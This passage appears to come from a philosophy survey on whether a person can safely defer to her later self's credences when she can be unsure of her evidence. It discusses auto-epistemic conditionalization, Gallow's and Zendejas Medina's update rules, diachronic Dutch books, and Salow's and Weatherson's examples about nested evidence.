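Das sees a conflict between Value and two other claims, that perception can give us evidence about the outside world and that people should update by conditionalization. A defender of Value could reject the first claim by restricting evidence to how things seem, but Das doubts that this is enough. For example, someone who expects scalding water puts a hand under a cold tap and, for a few seconds, mistakes the cold for heat. She doesn't feel heat, so she isn't in a position to know that she does. But she also isn't in a position to know that she isn't in a position to know it. Negative introspection can therefore fail even for sensations. A case with two sensations that she might misjudge separately would have the same structure as the sandalwood wall.

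The restriction also limits how much anyone can learn about the world. Das imagines an infant having her first experiences, who seems to see a hand. If her only evidence is that she seems to see one, she can be confident that something is there only if she was confident, before any experience, that her experiences would not deceive her in this way. Das finds it unclear what reason she could have had for that confidence. Changing the decision rule doesn't help much either, since the usual rivals to maximizing expected payoff include that rule as a special case. Giving up conditionalization is a more serious alternative, but it has its own difficulties.

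A defender of Value who accepts both of Das's claims has to deny, as Dorst does, that evidence from separate senses combines as it does in Das's wall example. Dorst's view also requires positive introspection. He argues that if rational certainty goes with knowledge, Value conflicts with the combination of two of Williamson's views, that knowledge is central to epistemology and that people can know things without being in a position to know that they know them. Dorst would give up the second view because it rests mainly on delicate arguments about margins for error.

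Williamson would give up Value in such cases. He holds that a person's evidence can be radically misleading about her own present epistemic position, and therefore about which actions are rational for her. His *Evidence of Evidence in Epistemic Logic* uses formal models to test the slogan that evidence of evidence is evidence, asking whether a person's present evidence that she has evidence for something is itself evidence for it. The slogan can fail badly in the clock model, where someone who learned only that her evidence favoured an even position could conclude that the position was odd. Dorst regards that as a reason to reject the model, whereas anyone who accepts the model has to reject the slogan as a general rule.

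The wall case forces a choice between two uncomfortable claims about ordinary perception. Anyone who keeps Value must say that the observer's confidence that the wall is both red and sandalwood isn't bound to rise. Since it does rise in RS, it must fail to rise in RO or in WS. In one of those states, then, she learns for certain that the wall is red, or that it is sandalwood, yet should be no more confident than before that it is both. That is hard to believe, because she has just confirmed half of what she expected and found nothing against the other half.

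Das must say that she can know before she opens the door that she will rationally become more confident, whatever the wall is like. On his view, this doesn't mean she should be more confident already, because the reason for the extra confidence doesn't exist yet. She will have it only once she has seen or smelled the wall, and it will be a different reason in different states. Each will be a good reason when she has it. But from outside the room she can also see that, if one sense has been fooled, the other will leave her more confident of something false.

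An account of what makes one perceptual certainty firmer than another would help to decide between Das and Dorst, if it were detailed enough to settle whether someone in RO could know that RS2 isn't actual. If there is such an account, Dorst's extra states are more than a device for saving the theorem. It would also help to have an account of "if" that settles whether the conditional she accepts in RO is the one she would be considering in RS. Without the first account, Das's description of the wall remains simpler, and it assumes little more than that eyes and noses can each be fooled without the other. The case for the clock is weaker, since it also requires her to know the limits of her eyesight in advance, and it leaves her with evidence about odd and even positions that is worse than none.

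## Whether the later self should update differently

Das and Dorst disagree about what evidence the observer in the sandalwood room can have, but both assume that she conditionalizes on it. One could instead accept Das's description of her evidence but hold that she should update on it differently.

A game with three cups shows how conditionalizing on the evidence can go wrong. A ball is equally likely to be under any of the cups. You guess the second cup, and Bonnie, who knows where the ball is, lifts one of the other two and shows you that it is empty. If both are empty, she picks one at random. Suppose your evidence is only that the ball isn't under the cup she lifted. Conditionalizing then raises your credence in the second cup from ⅓ to ½, whichever cup she lifts. Because your credence is bound to rise, deferring to your later self is unsafe. Given a choice between a sure 0.4 and a bet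 that pays 1 if the ball is under the second cup, you should take the 0.4 before she lifts a cup. Afterwards you will take the bet, so you expect to lose 1/15 by waiting.

Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, uses this game to argue that people who can be unsure what their evidence is should not conditionalize on it. He borrows a way of exploiting the game from Bernhard Salow. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, and you think there is a ⅓ chance that you are. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under the second cup if you are popular, and otherwise under one of the other two at random. The friend then shows you an empty cup, but never the second. Conditionalizing raises your confidence that you are popular to ½ whether or not you are, and further rounds raise it to ⅔, ⅘ and 8/9. Gallow calls this self-delusion and thinks that no sensible theory can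 permit it.

The remedy is to account for how you got the evidence. Bonnie has to lift the first cup if the ball is under the third, but she lifts the first only half the time if the ball is under the second. So after she lifts the first cup, the probability that the ball is under the second is still ⅓.

### Conditionalizing on having received the evidence

In 1998 Matthias Hild proposed a general rule of this kind, which he called *auto-epistemic conditionalization*. The later self conditionalizes on the proposition that she received the evidence she did, and not on the evidence itself. If the actual state is w, she conditionalizes the earlier self's probabilities on the set of states in which she would have had exactly the same evidence:

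R(w) = {v : E(v) = E(w)}

Geanakoplos used the same sets to describe what a more careful agent would work out, and Hild proposed making them part of the rule for updating.

In the ozone example, she still becomes certain of a in state a. State b is the only one in which her evidence leaves both states open, so R(b) = {b}. In b, she therefore becomes certain that the layer is not decaying instead of staying at ½.

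Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the same rule from the aim of having accurate probabilities. An update plan U assigns a set of probabilities to each body of evidence the later self might receive. Let A(ρ, w) be the accuracy of the probabilities ρ in state w, on some strictly proper measure. The earlier self's expectation of how accurate the plan will make her is:

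Σ π(w) · A(U(E(w)), w)

A plan has to assign the same probabilities in all the states where she receives the same evidence. Each such group of states is one of the sets R(w). Because the measure is strictly proper, the probabilities with the highest expected accuracy within each group are the earlier self's own, conditional on that group. The best plan is therefore the auto-epistemic one.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used a similar argument in 2006 to defend ordinary conditionalization. They group states by whether a piece of evidence is true, which matches grouping them by whether the later self receives it only if the later self receives each piece of evidence exactly when it is true. Schoenfield proves that this condition holds just when the evidence is factive and partitional. It fails in the ozone example, where the evidence received in b is also true in a. Under the Brier score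 for the later self's credence in a, conditionalizing on the evidence has an expected penalty of ⅛, and the auto-epistemic rule has none.

According to *Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina, 2023), Hild showed that only the auto-epistemic plan protects a person from a series of bets on which she is sure to lose. A bookmaker who offers one fixed bet to each self can't exploit the ozone scientists even if they conditionalize on their evidence, so Hild's result must depend on a wider range of bets.

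### How the rule restores the guarantee

The sets R(w) always form a partition. Every state w is in R(w), because E(w) = E(w). If R(w) and R(u) share a state v, then E(w) = E(v) = E(u), so R(w) = R(u). This argument doesn't assume factivity or either introspection principle. The later self now has the earlier self's probabilities conditioned on a cell of a partition, so the original proof of Value applies to her. The earlier self can therefore safely defer to her on any choice among fixed options.

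She also does at least as well as she would by conditionalizing on the evidence. A conditionalizer picks the same option wherever she has the same evidence, so she picks a single option for each cell. The auto-epistemic rule leads an agent to the best single option for each cell, so her expected payoffs match those of an agent with full introspection. In Geanakoplos's example without nesting, she expects 3/7, while a conditionalizer expects −1/7.

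In Williamson's unmarked clock example, the improvement is suspiciously large. Each position of the hand produces different evidence, so someone who follows the rule becomes certain of the exact position and wins every bet on whether it is odd or even, although her eyesight can't distinguish position 53 from 52 or 54.

Under the auto-epistemic rule, a person with less informative evidence can even learn more about where she is. Suppose positions x, y and z lie in a row, and one person's evidence is {x, y} at x, {x, y, z} at y, and {y, z} at z. Another person's sharper evidence is {x, y} at both x and y, and {z} at z. It rules out everything that the first person's does, and more at y and z. But if both follow the rule, the first always becomes certain of her position, while the second can't tell x from y. So only part of Blackwell's result holds for the evidence as originally described. Each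 earlier self can safely defer to her later self, but a better-informed later self may do worse than a less informed one.

Gallow's account of the rule helps explain why it restores Value. Suppose "evidence" means whatever a person can rationally be certain of. Someone who follows the auto-epistemic rule is always certain which evidence she received, so her evidence in this sense is partitional, and she conditionalizes on it in the ordinary way. The rule makes deference safe by removing the later self's uncertainty about her evidence. That doesn't mean a later self who still has that uncertainty is safe to follow.

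### Whether the later self can follow the rule

In b, the rule requires the ozone scientists to be certain of something their evidence doesn't settle. They could at least have checked for gamma rays. The person looking at a white wall under a red lamp has no sign that anything is wrong, but the rule requires her to be certain that the wall is white.

One objection is that the later self can't follow the rule if she can't tell what her evidence is. Schoenfield discusses a version from Aaron Bronfman, who holds that we should compare only plans that a person can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that it is hard to say whose view of the person's abilities should count. If the person's own view counts, a parent might rationally but wrongly believe that she can't help being certain that her child is the best player on the team. She would then be required to be certain of this even when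 the evidence showed that the child was mediocre and she was able to see that.

Schoenfield also replies that the accuracy argument concerns an ideal processor of information, so people's limitations don't matter to it. Ordinary conditionalization already requires people to be certain of everything their evidence entails, however hard it is to work out. The auto-epistemic rule adds one more operation on the same input. A person following it takes the proposition she has learned, forms the proposition that she has learned it, and conditionalizes on that.

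This is a good answer to the worry about ability. A person who conditionalizes on the ozone evidence already responds differently in the two states, since her credence in a is 1 if she is in a and ½ if she is in b. If she can do that without knowing which evidence she has, she might also be able to have credences of 1 and 0. But the objection can be about reasons instead. She can reach whatever her evidence entails by reasoning from the evidence alone, because it is true in every state the evidence leaves open. In b, her evidence leaves a open, and the proposition that she received this evidence is false in a. To become certain of that proposition, she would need a premise she doesn't have.

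Schoenfield concludes that if the rational plans are those that maximize expected accuracy, then people are rationally required to be certain of what they have learned. She doesn't claim that everyone ought to follow the rule, and she thinks that someone who can't accept this requirement should probably give up the link between rationality and expected accuracy. Changing what the plan responds to doesn't remove the need for certainty. If the rational response depends on how things appear, for example, the plan with the highest expected accuracy makes a person certain of how things appear.

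### Das's charge that the rule ignores evidence

Das's objection to the auto-epistemic rule is part of a more general argument. If a person's credence is guaranteed to rise, deferring to her later self is unsafe for at least one choice. Anyone who wants to preserve Value by changing the update rule must therefore avoid such rises, and Das argues that this is possible only by disregarding some of one's evidence.

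Das first assumes that evidence conclusively supports any proposition it entails. If evidence can be false, and the ozone scientists receive the evidence {a} in both states, then any plan has to assign them the same credence in a in both states. If this credence is higher than before, it was bound to rise, and if it is lower, their credence in b was bound to rise. The only alternative is to leave it at ½, as the auto-epistemic rule does, but this ignores their evidence, which entails a. Das adds that such a plan helps sceptics, because if being deceived would give someone the same evidence, she could never become more confident of anything she perceived.

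If evidence is always true, R(w) lies inside E(w), so someone who follows the auto-epistemic rule is certain of everything her evidence entails. Das therefore adds a symmetry principle: if learning Q would increase the support for P, learning P would increase the support for Q. Learning that a card is the five of spades would establish that it is black, so learning that it is black gives some support to its being the five of spades. Likewise, learning that the wall is red sandalwood would establish that it is red, so learning that it is red supports its being red sandalwood. But when the wall is red and ordinary wood, the auto-epistemic rule lowers the observer's credence that it is red sandalwood from 0.99 to 0.

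Someone who defends the rule could reply by appealing to the cup game. Taken alone, the fact that the first cup is empty supports the ball's being under the second. The way you learned it cancels that support, and nobody would accuse you of ignoring evidence if you stayed at ⅓. The defender could say that the same happens with the wall, because the observer would have learned more if it had been sandalwood. But in the cup game you know which cup Bonnie lifted and that she told you nothing else, while the observer doesn't know that she has learned nothing by smell. It would be reasonable for the observer to discount the sight of a red wall in this way only if she had some sign that her sense of smell had failed.

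### Plans that may go wrong

The auto-epistemic plan has the highest expected accuracy if the later self is sure to carry it out. Gallow drops this assumption. He imagines someone in a room with a screen and numbered buttons, each of which changes her credences in a way she has planned. She tries to press the button whose number is on the screen, but her hands shake, so she sometimes presses the wrong one without noticing. The screen represents what experience teaches her, and the buttons represent the updates she might make.

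Let T_f be the proposition that experience teaches her f and no more, and U_e the proposition that she makes the update planned for e. Under Gallow's rule, the probabilities P_e that she plans to adopt for e are:

P_e(q) = Σ π(q | T_f) · π(T_f | U_e), summing over every lesson f

The earlier self works out how likely each lesson is, given that she ends up making this update. She then averages her probabilities conditional on each lesson, weighted by how likely that lesson is. Gallow proves that, of the plans he counts as available to her, this one has the highest expected accuracy on strictly proper measures that score propositions one at a time. If she is certain to make the right update, the rule reduces to the auto-epistemic one, and in b the ozone scientists again become certain of b.

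Suppose instead that when the layer is decaying, the scientists have a one in five chance of missing the signal and updating as if there had been none. The probability that the layer is decaying and they make the update for silence is then 0.1, and the probability that it is sound and they make that update is 0.5. Given that update, the probability of a is 0.1/0.6, or ⅙, so they should plan to have that credence. The table compares three plans for scientists who make this error. Scientists who decline the bet get 0.

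| Gain in a, loss in b | Decide now | Defer, conditionalizing on the evidence | Defer, with the auto-epistemic rule | Defer, with Gallow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10, 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the auto-epistemic rule makes deferring a mistake. Scientists who missed the signal become certain that the layer is sound and turn down a bet that would have won them 10. Gallow's rule avoids this by leaving them some credence that they missed a signal.

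Gallow shows that under his rule the earlier self's credence in any proposition equals the credence she expects to have later. This rules out Salow's route to self-delusion, but it isn't enough for Value, since the anti-expert also meets this condition. The rule guarantees Value for bets on what experience has taught. After making the update for e, the later self's credence in T_f is π(T_f | U_e), and the possible updates form a partition, so the usual proof applies. In the ozone example, the guarantee covers every bet on the ozone layer.

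The guarantee doesn't extend to bets on which update she has made. Gallow's version of the clock has four equally likely positions, arranged in a circle, and four buttons. She presses the right button 80% of the time and each of its neighbours 10% of the time. By his rule, after pressing any button she is 66% confident that she pressed it, 16% confident of each neighbour, and 2% confident of the opposite button. Suppose a bet loses 1 if she pressed button 1, gains 3 if she pressed 2 or 4, and loses 12 if she pressed 3. She values the bet at 0.06 after pressing button 1, so she accepts it. She values it at −0.04 after pressing 2 or 4, and much lower after pressing 3, so she declines it in those cases. She therefore accepts the bet only when she has pressed button 1 and will lose 1, so her earlier self expects to lose ¼ by deferring.

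She would be safe on these bets too if each button made her certain that it was the one she had pressed. Gallow rejects that plan because her only reasons for thinking she pressed the right button are statistical. His own rule requires her to know in advance how often she makes each error. He offers no advice to people who might end up with probabilities they hadn't planned to adopt on any evidence.

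Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, also begin with people who carry out their plans unreliably. For instance, someone who plans to be certain of every truth will probably end up certain of some falsehoods. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, explains that they reject the standard assumption that a person will definitely update on a piece of evidence if it is true and definitely won't if it is false.

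Isaacs and Russell hold that a fact plays the role of evidence when a person's beliefs discriminate perfectly between cases where it holds and cases where it doesn't. The usual accuracy argument then supports planning to conditionalize on that fact. If the ozone scientists never miss a signal, their beliefs discriminate perfectly between a and b, and they should plan to be certain of b when there are no rays. If they miss one signal in five, their beliefs discriminate only between cases where a signal gets through and cases where none does. Conditionalizing on no signal getting through makes the probability of a ⅙, as Gallow's rule does. Deferring is safe in both cases because the facts they conditionalize on form a partition.

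Isaacs and Russell think the accuracy argument also extends to some cases in which a person's beliefs don't discriminate perfectly between any facts of interest. Those cases lack the partition that supports the proof of Value. The approach also makes evidence depend on how reliably a person would respond to the world, which the earlier self may not know.

Both proposals attribute failures of introspection to how the later self carries out her plan. According to Schwarz's *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, both assume that whenever introspection fails, the person has evidence that she doesn't respond rationally to her evidence. Schwarz finds this assumption puzzling at first but thinks it makes sense. Das would presumably resist it, since his observer believes exactly what her evidence supports and is fooled only by a lamp or a perfume. If Das is right, the proposals help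 a later self who makes mistakes, but they don't show what is wrong with a conditionalizer who makes none.

### Plans for what one has learned

Zendejas Medina accepts that the auto-epistemic plan is the most accurate one for someone who will respond differently to each body of evidence, but denies that the later self must carry it out. On his view, a rational person must carry out her best plan for a condition only if she has learned that the condition holds.

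His example is a poker player who rightly plans to raise if she has the best hand. The next card gives her the best hand, but she can't see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that someone has a better one. She isn't required to raise, because she hasn't learned that the condition of her plan is true. Likewise, someone can learn E without learning that she has learned E. She is then required to carry out her best plan for E, but isn't required to carry out her best plan for having learned E.

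He derives this view from two principles. The first is that if what a person learns doesn't rule out any state in which p is true, she has no reason to change her preferences among plans for p. The second is that if her evidence entails p, she should carry out the plan for p that she prefers. Learning E can't rule out any state in which E is true, so she should still prefer the plan for E that she chose beforehand, and because her evidence now entails E, she should carry it out. But her evidence may not entail that she has learned E, in which case the second principle doesn't apply to her plans for having learned E.

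In the ozone example, the scientists in state a have learned a and, as planned, become certain of it. In state b they have learned only that the state is a or b, which they already knew. Their most accurate plan for that condition is to give each state a credence of ½, so they keep the credences they had. Zendejas Medina thus keeps ordinary conditionalization and allows people to be rationally uncertain what their evidence is. On this basis, he offers two new arguments for conditionalizing, one about accuracy and one about practical planning.

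The drawback is that the earlier self evaluates each plan partly by states in which she won't use it. When she compares plans for "a or b", she counts how accurate they would be in a, although in a she will learn more and follow a different plan. This does no harm in the ozone example, where the evidence is nested. In the example without nesting, the plans for {a, b} and {b, c} are both credited with the winnings in b, though the later self will use neither plan there. Those winnings mislead her into betting in every state. On his view, therefore, deferring to the later self is exactly as safe as it is under Geanakoplos's theorem, and the earlier self still expects to lose 1/7 by deferring on that bet.

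In *Accurate Updating*, Schultheis agrees that the usual argument against conditionalization relies on assumptions that people who doubt introspection reject. But she argues that these people still face a real choice between conditionalizing and maximizing expected accuracy. Weatherson (2026) also lists a forthcoming paper by Ru Ye as part of the dispute over the update rule.

Whether the earlier self should defer depends largely on whether she can influence how her later self updates. If she is sure she can get her later self to follow the auto-epistemic plan, she can defer on any choice among fixed options, even if the later self has no reason she could recognize for her new beliefs. If the later self will instead believe what her evidence supports, and Zendejas Medina is right about what it supports, the earlier self still has to check whether the evidence is nested before deferring.

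## Which bets count as a test of safety

With nested evidence, the earlier self can safely leave any choice among fixed options to her later self, but some bookmakers can still exploit the pair. In the ozone example, a bookmaker who knows no more than they do can take 25 cents from them whether or not the layer is decaying. He does this by letting the later self's credence set the price of one of his bets. Philosophers disagree about whether such a loss shows irrationality.

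### How the bookmaker wins

The earlier self's credence in a, the state where the ozone layer is decaying, is ½. Her later credence in it will be 1 in a and ½ in b, so she expects it to rise:

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

Now suppose a ticket pays $1 in a and nothing in b. The later self will consider a price fair if it equals her credence in a. In a, she pays $1 for the ticket and gets $1 back. In b, she pays 50 cents and gets nothing. The earlier self expects to lose 25 cents, because the price averages 75 cents and the payout averages only 50.

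To make the loss certain, the bookmaker offers the earlier self another bet before any evidence arrives. She loses 25 cents in a and wins 25 cents in b, so she considers the bet fair.

| | State a | State b | Earlier self's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bet | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Price of the ticket | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Payment from the ticket | +1.00 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Total | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

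If she accepts only bets that favour her, he can improve each bet by a cent and still be sure of 23 cents.

The same method works whenever someone expects her credence in a proposition to change. If she expects it to rise, her expected loss on the ticket equals the expected rise. If she expects it to fall, the bookmaker buys tickets from her instead. The earlier bet then makes her loss the same in every state.

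She can't avoid the trap by raising her credence now. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) studies a coin toss with the same structure. If she starts at ¾, she will stay at ¾ when no signal comes, so her expected later credence rises to about 0.94. In general, if her credence is x, she expects it to rise by x(1 − x) on average, which is zero only if she is already certain.

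### Two tickets, two options

This loss doesn't contradict Geanakoplos's theorem, which covers only fixed options. A 50-cent ticket gains 50 cents in *a* and loses 50 cents in *b*. A $1 ticket gains nothing in *a* and loses $1 in *b*. These are different options, and the bookmaker offers the $1 ticket in *a* and the 50-cent ticket in *b*.

If the seller had to charge the same price in both states, he couldn't expect a profit. Below 50 cents, the later self buys in both states, as the earlier self would, and her expected payoff is positive. Between 50 cents and $1, she buys only in a, where the ticket wins, so her expected payoff is still positive. At 75 cents, for example, it is 12.5 cents.

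One can also describe the arrangement as a single fixed option that pays nothing in a and loses 50 cents in b. But the later self would refuse that option in b because she would value it at −25 cents. She accepts the ticket in b because she values it as a 50-cent ticket that might win, although it would have cost her $1 in a.

### From expected losses to sure losses

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) describes how Bas van Fraassen used bets made at different times to defend Reflection, which implies that one's credence should equal the credence one expects to have later. Such bets already featured in a prominent argument for conditionalization, and van Fraassen concluded that people should obey both principles. Some critics replied that Reflection is so implausible that this kind of argument must be flawed.

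According to Dorst and colleagues, Williamson shows in his discussion of Reflection (*Knowledge and Its Limits*, 2000, chapter 10) that many later selves who are unsure of their own probabilities should expect to lose if they buy each of a set of bets at the highest price they are willing to pay. Some of these later selves still satisfy Value.

Das, who presented his argument to Oxford's Jowett Society in 2018, strengthened this result from expected losses to sure ones. He showed that an update plan is immune to Dutch books over time exactly when it is both *transparent* and *reflective*. Roughly, a transparent plan leaves a person certain what her evidence is, and a reflective plan never guarantees a rise in her credence. Conditionalizing in the ozone example is reflective, because the person's credence doesn't rise in b, but it isn't transparent. If the person looking at the white wall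 can receive false evidence, conditionalizing is transparent but not reflective, because her confidence that the wall is red is bound to rise.

Das concludes that externalists about evidence can't easily use such bets to defend conditionalization. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, traces the difficulty to the theorems behind that defence, which assume that no two bodies of evidence a person might receive are compatible. In the ozone example, both possible bodies of evidence are true in a.

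### What fixed options can detect

Dorst and colleagues use a narrower test when they connect Value with sure losses. The bookmaker can offer only fixed options, and both selves can decline. If Value holds, he can't guarantee himself a profit. The earlier self could decline, so the bet she picks has an expected payoff of at least 0. By Value, she also expects the later self's choice to do at least as well as declining, so its expected payoff is at least 0 too. Together, the two choices can't have even an expected loss. Dorst and colleagues are inclined to doubt that losses show irrationality when the prices depend on the agent's credences, though they think the question needs more discussion.

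The narrower test still catches some later selves who are at fault. Zollman and Dorst compare the person who doesn't know her own credences with someone who always knows them but whose opinions are unstable. Applied to the ozone layer, their example is a scientist who is now certain that a decaying layer would send a signal. If no signal comes, she will lose that certainty and think it equally likely that the layer is sound or that it is decaying without one. Her later credence that the layer is decaying will be 1 with a signal and ½ without, exactly as in the original example. But she loses on two fixed bets:

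| | Decaying, with signal | Decaying, no signal | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability now | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Bet offered now | −1 | −100 | +2 |
| Bet offered later | 0 | +7 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −93 | −1 |

She accepts the bet offered now because its expected payoff is 50 cents. The later bet is worth nothing to her if a signal comes and $2 if none does, so she accepts it too. She is certain to lose at least $1.

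The original ozone scientists would avoid the loss. In their example the layer can't decay without a signal, so the later bet pays nothing in a and loses $3 in b, and they refuse it in b. Fixed options therefore distinguish someone who is unsure what her evidence is from someone who has changed her mind about how the evidence arises. A bookmaker who sets the price of each person's bets by her own credences profits from both, so he can't tell them apart. This is a good reason to prefer fixed options as a test of whether to defer.

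### What her own price tells her

The ozone scientists can also defend against the original trap. Suppose the later self has to post a price for the ticket. As she is about to write "50 cents", she could reason that she would post that price only in b. She would then become certain that the layer is sound, and the ticket would be worthless to her.

Zollman and Dorst think this creates a dilemma for people who reject Reflection. If the agent infers her credences from the bets she accepts, her uncertainty about them disappears as soon as she acts on them. If she doesn't, the bookmaker profits because she fails to use something she knows. They add that the uncertainty can still affect one decision. If a bet gains $2 in state a and loses $1 in state b, she accepts it in both states, so accepting it teaches her nothing about her credence.

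A bookmaker can set a similar trap even if he names all the prices himself. In Zollman and Dorst's example, he buys ten tickets from the earlier self for $5. Later he offers to sell one back for 99 cents. The later self accepts only in a, in which case he stops trading and keeps nine winning tickets. If she refuses, the state is b, and he sells her twenty worthless tickets for $10, which she thinks is a fair price. She loses $4.99 in a and $5 in b. If she learned from her refusal that the state was b, she would turn down the twenty tickets and keep the $5 from the first sale.

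This trap also relies on her judging each offer by itself. If she knew the bookmaker's whole plan, then in state a she would refuse the ticket at 99 cents to buy twenty winning tickets for $10, and would gain $5 overall instead of losing $4.99. Once she knows the plan, each course of action has a fixed payoff in each state, so she is again choosing among fixed options.

Her uncertainty about her credences can last only if she can't infer them from her actions. Zollman and Dorst suggest that random noise in her actions might prevent her from doing so. If she acts on her credence plus some noise, she can't conclude from buying a ticket at 50 cents that her credence is at least ½. But noise also makes a sure loss harder to define. Even someone who is 0.75 confident of heads and 0.75 confident of tails might happen to refuse one of the bets meant to exploit her. Value is easier to apply because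 it compares expected payoffs and doesn't need a bookmaker. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether restricting the bookmaker to fixed options is too generous to her.

### Arranging to hear good news

An expected rise in credence can seem objectionable even if nobody is betting. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, imagines wanting evidence that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if he is popular, and otherwise to shine a red light on it, and then he looks at the wall.

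If externalists are right about such walls, this has the structure of the ozone example. If he is popular, he sees a red wall and learns that he is; otherwise, he learns nothing. So if he starts with a credence of ½ that he is popular, his expected credence afterwards is ¾, with no risk of a fall. Salow finds it absurd that anyone could improve his evidence in this way.

He argues that more familiar ways of seeking flattering evidence fail too. Someone who reads only creationist books, hoping to gather evidence against evolution, already expects them to present the facts that are hardest for evolution to explain. If the facts are less impressive than she expected, they count in evolution's favour.

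Salow calls an inquiry biased if one expects it to increase the support for a proposition. This standard is weaker than the one Das uses, and the ozone example meets it. Salow's standard matches the test that uses credence-dependent prices, since the expected rise in support is also the expected loss on the ticket.

Salow shows that if evidence is always true and satisfies both introspection principles, no inquiry is biased in his sense. He also shows how to turn any failure of introspection into a biased inquiry. Every failure contains either a pair of states like the ozone example or three states like neighbouring positions on the unmarked clock. One can expect the probability of state a to rise in the first case, and that of the middle state in the second. One then asks the friend to link that state to being popular. Salow concludes that evidence must satisfy both principles. He calls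 this radical, and admits that it is hard to see how to accept it without falling into scepticism about the outside world.

An externalist could reply that a person needn't become more confident when she can't tell that her evidence has improved. Salow answers with an arrangement in which she can tell. If she is popular, the friend shows her a red wall and plays a real bird call. If she isn't, he tosses a coin to decide whether to replace the wall with a white one under a red light or the bird with a flute. The arrangement has the same structure as the sandalwood wall. If her credence in being popular starts at ½, it rises to 1 if she is popular and to ⅔ if she isn't. It would be strange for her to stay at ½ when she knows beforehand that her evidence will improve. Salow makes the same complaint about update rules that would keep her credence from rising.

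With the wall and the bird, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she is popular, whether or not she is. Beforehand she values that ticket at 50 cents, so she expects to lose 10 cents by deferring. The arrangement therefore fails the test with fixed options. With the wall alone, her evidence is nested, and she can safely defer on any choice between fixed options.

The wall alone is also less obviously absurd. Asking a friend to speak up only if the news is good is pointless, because you could infer the bad news from his silence. But an externalist denies that someone looking at the wall can notice that she has learned nothing. Her desire to feel popular doesn't make her later choices unsafe either, because the comfort of believing something depends on the later self's credence and so isn't part of the payoff of any fixed option.

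Williamson is more resigned to failures of Reflection. Salow quotes him as saying "We must cross that bridge when we come to it", meaning that people can't use knowledge before they have it. Salow replies that Williamson is in fact the optimist, since on his view people have a convenient way to improve their evidence for whatever they would like to believe.

### When her opinion changes the terms

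Many decisions people put off have terms that don't depend on what they will think. A patient who waits for a scan before agreeing to an operation faces the same risks from surgery whether the scan leaves her confident or doubtful. Similarly, someone who waits to hear more about a job before accepting it is offered the same advertised salary whatever they come to think of the job.

Even naming a price needn't expose the later self to a loss. Suppose a machine picks a price for the ozone ticket at random between 0 and $1. The bettor states the most she will pay, and buys at the machine's price if it is lower. Her best limit equals her credence. If the earlier self sets the limit at 50 cents, her expected payoff is 12.5 cents. If she lets the later self set it, it rises to 18.75 cents, because the later self sets a limit of $1 in state a and 50 cents in state b. Each limit has an average payoff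 in each state that doesn't depend on her opinion, so choosing a limit is also choosing among fixed options.

She is in danger when she has to trade at exactly the price she thinks fair, or when the other party knows what she thinks and sets the price accordingly. Realistic examples are a dealer who can read a customer's enthusiasm and a negotiator who tests her with a small offer before making a large one. In the ozone case, such a dealer would charge 50 cents only when the ticket was worthless. He could profit without knowing anything about ozone, as long as he could read her confidence better than she could.

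The earlier self should therefore ask whher later self would face the same terms if she held a different opinion. If the terms would be the same, nested evidence is enough to make deferring safe. If they would change with her opinion, the earlier self has reason to fix a maximum price in advance or rule out the trade. In the ozone example, a maximum of just under 50 cents would protect her from the dealer, because her later self could not pay more for the ticket than the earlier self thinks it is worth.

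## Where the nested-evidence result stops

Geanakoplos's theorem about nested evidence applies only when there are finitely many states and the less informed self's evidence is partitional. Weatherson shows that if the less informed self's evidence isn't partitional, she may be the better one to rely on. He also shows that if there are infinitely many states, a person with nested evidence may lose by deferring at all.

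### When the less informed self does better

Weatherson's first model has three equally likely states and a bet that gains 3 in w1, gains 9 in w2 and loses 6 in w3. Declining pays 0. Two later selves both have factive, positively introspective and nested evidence, and one is better informed than the other.

| State | Payoff of the bet | Less informed: states left open | Her estimate of the bet | Her payoff | Better informed: states left open | Her estimate of the bet | Her payoff |
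|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 3 | w1, w2, w3 | 2 | 3 | w1, w3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| w2 | 9 | w2, w3 | 1.5 | 9 | w2 | 9 | 9 |
| w3 | −6 | w3 | −6 | 0 | w3 | −6 | 0 |
| Expected payoff | 2 | | | 4 | | | 3 |

If the earlier self decides, it will accept the bet, for an expected payoff of 2. It should expect a payoff of 4 if the less informed later self decides, but only 3 if the better informed one does.

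The two selves choose differently only in w1. Each counts the possible loss of 6 in w3 against the bet, although in w3 she would know she was in w3 and decline. The less informed self also counts the possible gain of 9 in w2, which outweighs the loss. The better informed self has correctly ruled out w2, so she weighs only the gain of 3 against the loss of 6 and turns down a bet she would have won.

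The payoffs don't have to be finely tuned. With equal probabilities, the better-informed self does worse whenever the loss in w3 is larger than the gain in w1 but smaller than the gain in w2. Its expected payoff is then lower by a third of the gain in w1.

One extra piece of knowledge in one state can be enough. Suppose the less informed self recognizes w3 and otherwise learns nothing, like the scientists in the ozone example. The better informed self has the same evidence, except that in w1 she also knows that the state isn't w2. Both selves' evidence is again nested, and the same bet again gives them expected payoffs of 4 and 3.

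### The option she would take now

Suppose the three selves are one person in the morning, at noon and in the evening, and at noon she has the less informed self's evidence. In the morning, she would rather have her noon self decide than her evening self. But by her probabilities at noon, waiting until evening is at least as good as any option she could take immediately, so her morning preference doesn't imply that she should decide at noon.

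| State | Best option at noon, by her probabilities | Leaving it to the evening self | Whatever her noon evidence recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| w2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| w3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

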